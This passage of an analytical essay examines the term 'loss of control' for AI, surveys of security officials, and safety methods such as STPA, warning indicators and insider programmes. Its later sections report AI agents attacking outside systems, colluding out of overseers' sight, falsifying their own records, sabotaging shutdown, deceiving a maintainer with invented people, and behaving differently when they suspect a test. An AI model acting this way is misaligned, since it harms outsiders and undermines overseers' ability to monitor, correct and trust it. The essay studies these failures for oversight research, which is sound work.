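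Officials may also have picked up the phrase from AI companies. Apollo Research found "loss of control" in some developers' safety policies and in the documents they publish with new models. Officials who read those would have encountered it as an AI term rather than an aviation term.

The timing of the US policy shift favours explanations that involve something that changed. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Trump administration began in 2025 by ordering officials to end its predecessor's AI rules, then issued two more cautious directives on 2 and 6 June 2026. AI systems had changed a great deal by then, but the older meanings of "loss of control" had not, so those meanings alone cannot explain the shift. Officials may have paid attention because the models were stronger and understood the risk more easily because the words were familiar, but no public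 evidence separates the effect of the wording from that of the models.

### What the 2026 survey measured

The best data on what security officials think come from the survey IST published in September 2026. IST recruited through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered each participant $150. It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Among those with government experience, 47 per cent had worked in the Defense Department and 21 per cent in the intelligence agencies. The work was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

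The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 per cent, but 87 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent.

Respondents were more concerned about misuse by adversaries than about loss of control. When they ranked the top three threats from AI to national security, 72 per cent included such misuse, for example to build biological or cyber weapons. Only 39 per cent included people gradually ceding agency to AI, the slow form of lost control. This isn't surprising, since security officials have dealt with hostile people throughout their careers.

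A separate question about military uses gives the hypothesis some support. The top-ranked risk, which 62 per cent of respondents placed in their top three, was that AI would speed up operational decisions beyond human command and control. This option describes an AI risk in military terms. But IST wrote the options, so the result shows only that officials accept the description, and not that they would have come up with it themselves.

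The open answers are more useful here because respondents chose their own words. On loss of control, one worried about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied", which is a concern about dependence. Others connected it with weak cybersecurity, which could let systems escape or let thieves take model weights and weapons designs. Those answers partly follow the information security meaning of "control". IST published only a selection of the answers, so nobody outside the institute can count how many respondents mentioned pilots, missiles or feedback.

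The figures also suggest that many respondents did not take "outside human control" to mean a catastrophe. IST asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050. Only 26 per cent put it at 10 per cent or higher, and most chose a lower range, even though this question covered a longer period and any AI-caused catastrophe, including misuse. A typical respondent apparently expected that AI might well get out of control within ten years and that people would probably survive it without enormous loss. This is close to the pilot's meaning, in which control can be lost and regained, and far from the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition. If familiar wording did help officials accept the risk, some of them may have accepted a milder risk than the researchers meant.

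IST's staff have sometimes overstated the results. At the launch, the lead researcher called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Their median estimate was 33 per cent, which does not support that description. IST also reported that 61 per cent rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That figure covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 of the 111 respondents.

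This evidence cannot show what effect the wording had. IST reports no test that randomly gave some respondents the phrase "outside human control" and others "misaligned" or "rogue". Everyone also saw the answer options in the same order, and IST calls its analysis primarily descriptive. Comparing answers to two different questions would not isolate the effect of the wording either, because the questions describe different risks as well as using different words.

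A second difficulty is that most respondents already knew the subject. Over 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent dealt with AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. They had probably met the phrase many times and formed their opinions from research, briefings and experience with AI tools. IST acknowledges that its sample may contain too many people who consider AI an important issue. To find out whether familiar wording persuades sceptical officials, researchers would need to survey officials who had not yet thought much about the subject.

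The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so publicity about that incident cannot explain the concern. Publicity about stronger models could, because the survey opened just after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos.

IST could learn a little more by comparing groups of respondents in the data it already has. About 35 per cent named defence, command and control or weapons as an area of expertise, and 28 per cent named diplomacy. If the older meanings of "control" influenced the answers, the defence specialists should have rated the chance of losing control higher than the diplomats did. With so few people in each group, only a large gap would be convincing, and even a large gap might exist because the defence specialists know more about how machines fail.

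### Experiments on wording

Researchers have tested the effect of words about AI, mostly on the general public. In an early survey, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, randomly assigned people one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and asked which applications used that technology. Because every group saw the same applications, any reliable difference in their answers had to come from the term. GovAI ran ten such tests and set a threshold for each that was ten times stricter than usual, since one test in 20 would otherwise look significant by chance. None of the four terms named a risk, but the same design would suit "loss of control" well.

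*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is closer in subject. It tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. But these themes involve different harms, so people may have responded more to messages about jobs because they care more about that harm, whatever the wording. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also concerns the public. Its researchers tried out ways of explaining AI in 50 short interviews in 2022 and another 50 in 2024, then tested a refined set on more people.

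Schiff and Schiff (2024) tested how US state legislators reacted to different ways of framing AI, and found stories about its effects just as persuasive as expert information. This suggests that politicians do not need technical evidence to engage with the subject, so wording could matter. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 about AI's effects and regulation. Neither study sampled security officials, and there appears to be no published experiment testing how they respond to different names for the same AI risk.

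Without experiments, the third prediction has to be judged by how rival wordings have fared in practice, and several have done well. ControlAI asked lawmakers to support a statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. People had told the group that no lawmaker would sign anything so strong, but one in three of those it briefed did, according to García Martínez. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers backed a campaign to recognise "superintelligence" as a threat to national and global security. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, had already adopted the language of existential risk in September 2023, which AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* criticises.

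These are politicians, and a different wording might have won over half of them instead of a third. But writers who address security professionals also use other terms. A paper from CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Danzig, calls the risk to the American national security enterprise "misalignment". The paper separates misalignment from sabotage because misalignment can arise in training with no adversary involved. This distinction addresses a misunderstanding that "loss of control" invites, which leads officials to ask who has taken over the system. In Britain, RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* treats AI systems as possible insiders, like employees who might betray their organisation. Staff who vet employees would find this at least as familiar as "loss of control". If familiarity does persuade security officials, they may be responding to a kind of problem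 they already know how to manage, whatever it is called.

### China's official term

China provides a rough comparison because its official term, the everyday word *shikong*, has a different history from the English phrase. The Chinese standards committee used *shikong* in its first framework, a year after the British summit papers and a year before SB 53.

In December 2025 the Centre for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University published an entry on *shikong* by Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*. Li found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing, although officials had been using it for more than a year. He combined the ordinary meaning of control with a requirement from a text on command and control technology, that a controller must be able to assess a thing accurately and correct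 its course. In Li's definition, people lose control of an AI system when it does not operate according to the goals they intended, or when they cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

Li also borrowed two tests that international law uses to decide when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li proposed applying these tests with an AI system in place of the armed group. A developer that trains an agent and sets its tasks might have overall control of it, but lack effective control of a break-in that nobody ordered.

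This explanation through older meanings fits the first prediction, and it is more explicit than anything in the British summit papers. But it came after the official use of the term, so it cannot have caused that use. The glossary also shows how broad the word is. Li lists terrorists' use of AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons as a form of *shikong*, though British officials would call it misuse.

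The Chinese case suggests that a government can adopt the idea of AI loss of control before it has a technical definition. The everyday meaning may be enough, perhaps in English too. The comparison is weak, though, because China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, so its officials had met the British version of the idea before they published their own. A standards committee is also not a security agency, and one glossary entry cannot show how Chinese generals or intelligence officers understand the word.

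### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could test the wording by giving security officials the same one-page description of an AI system that pursues the wrong aim and resists correction, and randomly varying the name given to the problem. Some officials would read "loss of control", others "misalignment", and the rest perhaps "rogue AI" or no name at all. Each official would then estimate the risk, divide a budget between it and other threats, and decide whether to request a further briefing. They would also describe in their own words what they thought had gone wrong, because an official who gave the risk more money but described a hacker would have accepted a different risk from the one on the page.

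Participants should include people who have worked with nuclear weapons, military aircraft or command systems, as well as officials who have not. If the hypothesis is right, "loss of control" should have a greater advantage among those who knew the older meanings. If it persuades both groups equally well, it may be a good phrase for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Most participants should also be new to AI policy, because otherwise their responses would mainly reflect what they had already heard.

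Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 50 per cent of officials would request a briefing on "misalignment" and 60 per cent on "loss of control". Researchers would need about 385 officials for each wording, or 770 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance. With IST's 111 respondents split in two, the difference would have to be about 26 points for the same chance of detection. Testing whether the advantage of "loss of control" is ten points greater among people with the older background would take roughly four times as many officials, or about 3,100. At IST's response rate, researchers would have to invite nearly 10,000 officials, a group that a forecasting researcher quoted by Mauro calls "very difficult to reach". Military staff colleges might be the most practical place to start, because they teach large numbers of mid-career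 officers.

An experiment could show that the wording can persuade officials, but not that it did so in 2023. To establish that, historians would need the drafts of the British summit papers, the emails about them, and interviews with the people who replaced the "non-aligned" AI of the 2021 strategy with "loss of control". Notes from early briefings at MI5, the Pentagon and the State Department would be even more useful, because the officials' questions would help show which meaning of "control" they had in mind.

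## Older safety and warning methods applied to AI, 2025 to 2026

Methods from the older fields could help researchers find out how people might lose control of an AI system, even if the familiar wording persuaded nobody. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried several of these methods. They mostly showed that the methods can be used on AI, and less often that they find anything new.

### Safety as a control problem

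Traditional safety analysis looks for parts that could break, so it would not have prevented the accident with the Navy pilot's live missile, in which every part worked as designed. In STAMP, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model, safety depends on constraints, the limits a system has to stay within. Controllers enforce these limits, and they include managers, companies and regulators as well as machines and operators. An accident happens when the controllers as a whole fail to enforce a constraint.

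Each controller relies on a process model of what the system is doing and how it will respond. An operator with an outdated process model can make a sensible decision that turns out to be dangerous. Barrett and colleagues cite Leveson's observation that controls often weaken over time, for example because years without an accident make an organisation complacent. If investigators address only the event that triggered an accident, those weaknesses remain.

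System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies this model before an accident happens. It has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad enough conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part, by which actions and with what feedback.
3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. A controller might fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or act for too long or too short a time.
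4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action, or prevent a correct action from having its effect.

On the 737 MAX, for instance, MCAS should not have pushed the nose down, because the aircraft was not stalling. The fourth step would lead analysts to the single faulty sensor.

### An AI agent that monitors chats

Barrett and colleagues tried STPA on AI using an invented case in which an intelligence agency has legal access to the group chats of suspected terrorists. An AI agent reads the chats and flags any that suggest somebody is planning a bombing, and an intelligence officer follows up the flags. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a planned bombing that nobody has identified. The table gives one failure for each part of the control loop.

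| Part | Who or what it is | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Officials who oversee the monitoring | They miscalculate the agent's error rate and adjust it wrongly |
| Sensor | People who check a sample of chats and compare the flags with other intelligence | The agent predicts which chats they will check, and follows its instructions only on those |
| Actuator | People who update the agent's software and instructions | Testing and approval delay an update after the suspects have changed their code words |
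| Controlled system | The AI agent and the officer who receives its flags | The agent, which its developers trained to value privacy, does not flag a threat because doing so would identify people |

The sensor would be weak even with an honest agent. If the agent misses 10 threats among 10,000 chats and the checkers read 100 chats at random, they have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of the misses. That chance falls to zero if the agent can predict which chats they will read.

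In another of the paper's scenarios, the controllers order the agent to flag every chat that contains a certain term. The agent works out that this would overwhelm the officers with false alarms, and ignores the order. The controllers notice and force it to comply, which makes a missed bombing more likely. A military commander might say the controllers lost control when the agent disobeyed and regained it when the agent complied. Under STPA, the test of control is whether the system stays safe, so forcing the agent to comply is the unsafe control action.

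The exercise shows that analysts can apply STPA to a system containing AI, and that doing so prompts them to look beyond the AI model. Because the agency is hypothetical, the exercise is not evidence that the failures would occur. Barrett and colleagues did not compare STPA with other methods and do not claim that their framework is the best. They also left out groups of AI agents working together, although OpenAI's agents communicated with one another in the 2026 incident.

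The paper calls it "an open question" whether the framework would work for AI as capable as people, or more so. If people could not control such a system at all, there would be no effective control structure to draw. The paper says that trying to draw one could still be worthwhile, because it might convince designers that they should not build the system.

### Hazards that STPA found

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) provides a better test of STPA because it applies the method to a safety argument that other researchers had already published. The argument concerned an AI agent working inside an AI company, and STPA identified human, organisational and technical causes of failure that the argument had not made explicit. However, the argument was only a sketch and was not meant to cover everything. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have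 found the same causes.

Evidence from ordinary software is more encouraging. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to look for weaknesses in an online service. They found several defects, and if these had been found earlier, at least four major incidents would probably have been prevented. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it is based on incidents that really happened, and none of the AI studies has evidence of that kind.

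*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed application to AI. It uses public documents to reconstruct how a typical leading AI company might supervise an agent that writes the company's code. It then applies STPA and two related methods, one that checks a plan for missing responsibilities and one that examines how everyday work can gradually weaken safeguards.

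The check for missing responsibilities found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the published plans named somebody who could expand an agent's deployment, but nobody who could reduce it, though the company may have such a person and not have said so. STPA showed how an order to stop the agent could come too late if the warning was delayed or the company took too long to decide.

The study of everyday work found problems that can arise without a broken part or bad intention. Human reviewers read the agent's explanation of its code along with the code, so they may confirm only that the code does what the agent said. When the company installs a new model, the monitoring may still be tuned to the old one. Anthropic and OpenAI have described reviewing their agents' sessions after the sessions end, so a warning could arrive when the code is already in use.

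Carlucci and colleagues say that tests of the model alone would have revealed none of this. They are right, but the comparison favors STPA from the start, because no test of a model's abilities could show that nobody has the authority to withdraw it. A harder test would give the same company's records to a team using STPA and to a team of experienced reviewers working without it, then compare how many of the following year's incidents each team predicted. Carlucci and colleagues had no internal records and could not confirm that any of their hazards occurs in practice. They also used language models to suggest many of the scenarios, and they warn that the results are a list of candidates.

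### Indications and warning

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts developed a method called indications and warning to detect when an enemy was preparing to attack. They agreed in advance on indicators, such as military deployments, that would suggest these preparations. An indication was evidence that one of these things was happening.

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) proposed seven indicators for AI loss of control:

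- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong aim while appearing aligned
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people in charge
- deception that systematically gives people false beliefs
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as obtaining access or tools without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, or learning a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere
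- drift, or gradually becoming less aligned during use

IST matched these to cases that others had documented. In one experiment by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials, which IST counted as self-preservation. IST also proposed a warning scale modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
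| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrective measures fail, with harm on a large scale |

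The scale is hard to apply to real events. One of IST's cases is the coding agent that deleted a company's production database in 2025. The agent also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that nobody could undo the deletion. IST called the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But it also found three indicators (deception, self-preservation and scheming), along with concealment and harm, all of which appear under level 4. IST does not make clear whether level 4 requires every condition or only some.

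The later break-in at Hugging Face is hard to classify because it began in OpenAI's training and tests, which points to level 1, yet it compromised another company's systems. A scale that separates research from real use needs a rule for tests that affect outside systems.

IST took no position on the current level. It has shown that people can sort known cases under its indicators, but not that the indicators give warning of new ones. All its cases came from earlier research and incident reports, so it identified no new hazards. The practical benefit would be a common vocabulary that lets a company and a government agree beforehand on which signs call for which response. That response would have to start early, because IST warns that by level 4, systems may already be in wide use and may act faster than people can contain them. A slower response requires a lower alarm threshold, as it does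 for unstable systems in control theory.

### Misaligned AI as an insider

IST's scale describes the overall danger, not which AI systems a particular agency should trust with its secrets. Security services already make such decisions about their staff. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose that the US government make them about AI models too.

In American policy, an insider threat is someone with authorised access who uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", in a way that harms national security. The definition does not require malice or an outside enemy, so it fits misalignment better than rules written to keep intruders out. AI models increasingly have such access too. The Pentagon has put them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. But most insider policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so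 they may not cover software.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend that agencies test each model by trying to provoke misconduct in the setting where it will be used, monitor it continuously after deployment, and add controls that prevent harm even if testing and monitoring miss the misconduct. They also recommend that agencies decide in advance which behaviours would lead them to revoke a model's access, much as an official can lose a security clearance.

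So far this is a proposal, and the memo does not test whether an insider programme would catch a misaligned model. Its evidence is that models have attempted blackmail, sabotage and covert leaks in experiments, and it acknowledges that they may not behave the same way in real use. Its claim that the risk from AI is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people is too strong, if only because a model has no debts or past employers for investigators to check.

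*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that many security schemes for classifying threats assume an outside attacker, so they misclassify an agent that acquired the wrong goal in training. The survey calls such an agent an "agentic insider threat" and defines it as one that behaves correctly whenever anyone tests it. Its claim that no test before deployment can detect such an agent is true only because of this definition. Some misaligned agents do misbehave in tests, as the o3 trials showed.

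In one modest example, guidance on human insiders exposed a gap in an AI safety argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the safety argument for a company called RobotCorp with advice on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. The safety argument assumed that the AI was misaligned and focused on detecting its actions. It did not address the possibility that the AI might help an outsider get into RobotCorp's systems, and it covered leaks of commercial secrets only briefly.

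### Control as setting and getting goals

STPA, warning indicators and insider programmes all start from a system that somebody needs to restrain. Chin and colleagues instead define control in terms of what people want, as setting goals and reliably achieving them. The outcome must also depend on what people do, so nobody controls the sunrise, however reliable it is, or a lottery draw, even if they win.

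They list four requirements, which their example of a delivery company can illustrate:

- Goal-setting: the company can choose its targets, and replace them if they prove unattainable.
- A working control loop: it can find out where its parcels are, decide what to do and act on the decision.
- Requisite variety: it has enough ways to cope with breakdowns, snow and sudden demand. Spare lorries do not count if managers would never send them out.
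- Aligned subgoals: what the drivers are trying to do serves what the company is trying to do. A bonus for speed could undermine this if drivers began leaving parcels at the wrong addresses.

Control can fail at any of these points, and AI can contribute to each failure. An Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount against company policy is an example of misaligned subgoals. Courts could lose control for lack of requisite variety if AI-generated evidence arrived faster than they could examine it, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone or took over the court. The best argument for the broader approach is that an STPA of the company that made the AI might not include the courts at all.

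The account is conceptual and its real cases were already public, so it organises known hazards but has not yet been shown to find one that other methods missed. Its breadth also makes it hard to use as a test. Chin and colleagues let the meaning of "reliably" depend on the context and on who sets the goal, so a judge who wants cases finished quickly and a defendant who wants every document checked could disagree about whether the same court was still in control.

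## Where the analogies mislead

Anyone who borrows a method from an older field also borrows its assumptions about the thing being controlled. People who compare AI to an aircraft or a warhead may assume that it has no aims of its own, that it is one object in a known place, and that somebody once had it under control. They may also assume that its failures will be frequent and survivable, that corrections will take effect, and that more control is better than less. Two incidents in July 2026 tested most of these assumptions.

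### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws when many of them attacked Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

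Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unnoticed faults in the test. They had found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but thought an automatic scorer would check how they got the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

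Weak containment made the attack possible, so it partly resembles an engineering failure. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, so it does not look like a misread order. They joined anyway, partly because they expected the shared research to be useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". A commander would call this the pursuit of other aims, because the agents were trying to get a passing score while OpenAI wanted to measure a skill.

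The other incident occurred when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies ten runs in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with its model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

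AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so this was not a containment failure. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected earlier tests to the internet, and AISI had done so deliberately. Martin saw a lack of monitoring as the common failure.

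AISI's case only partly resembles a misread order. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and errors in some of the instructions led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task.

A later study gives evidence against simple misunderstanding. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for describing the maintainer as a simulated character. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding tools, which human programmers use too. All the clearly invalid reasons they found pointed towards a simulated target, whereas an agent that was merely confused would presumably make some mistakes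 in the other direction. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks, but they had little information about the training.

The AISI case therefore lies between a misread order and the pursuit of other aims. The model pursued the goal it was given, but without the limits its operators assumed.

### A system with aims that recognises tests

A coded lock on a warhead works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. An aircraft also behaves the same way in service as on test flights, apart from differences in conditions that engineers can list. Engineers, pilots and nuclear weapons officers all rely on this consistency. Commanders cannot rely on soldiers to behave the same way when unobserved, because soldiers have aims of their own and know when an officer is present.

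AI agents can recognise tests too. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated tasks, each with an opportunity to attack somebody outside the exercise. Six of the eight sometimes tried to deliver an attack. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 never prepared an attack. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models behaved better or were only better at spotting tests.

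A regulator who thought of models as aircraft types might approve the newer ones because of their lower attack rates. The opposite mistake is to dismiss bad behaviour because the model's output described the situation as a simulation. In AISI's incident, the output described a real person this way. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model's output describes everything around it as unreal.

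At least 20 per cent of the OpenAI agents in METR's sample also showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the target was the automatic scorer, not people. Even so, control theory has no ordinary term for a controlled system that alters its own gauge readings. A monitor can also fail without any tampering. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably have raised no alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

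The best reply is to compare AI with human subordinates instead of machines, as the proposals for insider programmes do. This comparison allows for aims and concealment, but it can mislead in another way. Security services learn a lot about people by interviewing them. In AISI's experiments, six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said that an attack would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depended on the question, and was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. An agency that vetted a model by questioning it could still learn very little about what the model would do halfway through a difficult task.

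### Software that is not in one place

Software can be in many places at once, which is one reason Danzig thought nuclear weapons were the easier case. Nuclear custodians can count their warheads and guard the building that holds them, and an air traffic controller who loses contact with an aircraft is looking for only one aircraft.

The July incidents show that an agent's work can continue after its run ends, even if the agent never copies itself. One agent in AISI's test left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts. OpenAI's agents similarly left their findings on the message board, where others continued the work.

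Lawmakers who picture a single machine may require an off switch for each system and consider the problem solved. A developer could meet that requirement, but switching off the system could still leave behind accounts, messages and stolen passwords. An emergency plan also needs a way to find and remove them.

The strongest reply is that software needs computers, whose owners can turn them off. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its security alert. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents at four leading companies plausibly had the means to start small unauthorised deployments, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to shut them down. That assessment predates the July incidents, and the answer may change as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes simplified tests of one relevant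 skill, the ability of models to replicate themselves across computers.

### Control that nobody may have had

A pilot who recovers from a stall returns to a condition that engineers have tested and described. The word "loss" suggests that AI has a similar condition to return to. Chin and colleagues credit Lee (2021) with the objection that nobody ever had control of AI, which would mean that no such condition exists.

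The objection is substantive because developers find out what a model will do by testing it after training, so they have no design specification of its safe limits. A model may also behave well because it lacks the ability to do harm. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to complete an attack in the simulated tasks, the main reason they gave was a practical obstacle rather than the harm the attack would do. If a model refrains only because it cannot succeed, making it more capable will remove that restraint.

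AISI's account describes limits that went out of date. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. It had also not been clear that models with alignment training needed an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. An airline would make the same mistake if it applied one aircraft's flight envelope to a faster successor. Officials also make it if their emergency plan ends with a return to normal operation that nobody has shown to be safe.

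Chin and colleagues answer the objection well by arguing that control has levels and degrees and depends on whose control is in question. People can lose control of a detail and keep control of the larger outcome. During the attack, OpenAI did not control what its agents were doing, but it could still end their runs. Hugging Face lost control of part of its systems and reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Both companies lost some control that they had previously had. The objection shows that nobody had complete control, but commanders and teachers do not have that either. It is still a strong objection to any plan that depends on knowing a model's safe limits.

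### Learning from failures

Aviation became safer partly because investigators could study many accidents, none of which threatened the industry's survival. The July incidents resemble this pattern in that they did limited damage and the organisations responsible published accounts of them.

Anthropic has also reviewed its records, much as an airline routinely reviews flight data. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Anthropic's models entered real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. A first search covered about 141,000 records and found three of these cases. The company then discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained the fourth case, from January. A much wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious. This is encouraging, but the January case had gone unnoticed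 for about seven months, whereas an airline always knows when it has lost an aircraft.

Learning from an incident also depends on access to the evidence. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, and the two agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says it disclosed any redaction important to its conclusions. METR could not run the main model involved. It acknowledged that when making some decisions about the report, it considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate, but it stands by its conclusions.

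Aviation investigators usually have legal powers and do not need the airline's invitation. METR wants something closer to this. According to The Decoder, it has called for investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

Governments could set up an incident-reporting scheme for AI and wrongly expect aviation's results. Reporting alone would not give investigators the powers that aviation investigators have. An aircraft type may also fly for decades, so a repair made after one crash can prevent many others, while AI developers often replace a model within months. Some AI failures, of the kind that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers, might be too severe for anyone to learn from afterwards.

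Supporters of the aviation model can reply that airlines learn from near misses as well as crashes, and that AI now has plenty of near misses. Lessons may also outlast a single model. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same kind of attack in models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a remedy that works for one might help with others. Researchers would still have to show that the remedy had changed the model's behaviour outside tests as well as in them.

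### Orders and corrections

Commanders expect a subordinate who has understood a correction to act on it. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists six ways this could fail with military AI agents. Sahoo finds no counterpart in traditional automation for four of them, and only a limited or partial one for the other two. The last column of the table shows closer matches from human organisations.

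| Sahoo's failure | What goes wrong | A similar older case |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an instruction differently from the operator | A Patriot operator switched the battery to "ready" as a preparation, and it fired |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but adjusts its plan so that little changes | A subordinate acknowledges an order and carries on as before |
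| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgement | The Kaiser's generals told him in 1914 that the mobilisation plan could not change |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small steps add up to something that nobody can undo | Operators at Chernobyl kept withdrawing control rods to hold the power steady |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent falls out of date | The crew of the USS John S. McCain did not know which station controlled which propeller |
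| Cascade severance | Agents react defensively to one another until people can no longer correct the group | No close match, though a false alarm at Duluth did spread to another base |

Sahoo's remedy is to score the quality of control, which makes control a matter of degree. The score is the lowest of six measurements, one for each failure. If it drops, the agents lose some of their freedom to act.

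He illustrates this with eight drones watching a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false data about a target, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander orders the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which limits all the drones to actions people can reverse. The commander then resets the disobedient drone's beliefs, and the score recovers to 0.86.

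Sahoo invented the scenario and all its numbers, so it illustrates the score but is not evidence that the score would work. The example also shows a weakness in the score. The drone carried out 40 per cent of the correction, and the minimum for a correction of that size was 60 per cent, giving a ratio of 0.67, above the alert level of 0.6. The drones lost their freedom only because a separate measure of the gap between their beliefs and the commander's had fallen to 0.58. If the drone had disobeyed to the same extent but reported beliefs closer to the commander's, the score would have led only to closer monitoring.

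AISI's experiments provide evidence about how a model responds to corrections. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from a point just before it submitted the malicious code, with simulated responses in place of the internet. They also edited the summary of past work that the model relies on during a long task. After they made 16 changes to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, the model continued the attack in all 25 trials. When they added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

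The direct order therefore worked in 22 of 25 trials, far better than the facts alone. It might have worked even better in the model's main instructions, where an operator would normally put it. But three failures in 25 are too many if the order is meant to protect a stranger.

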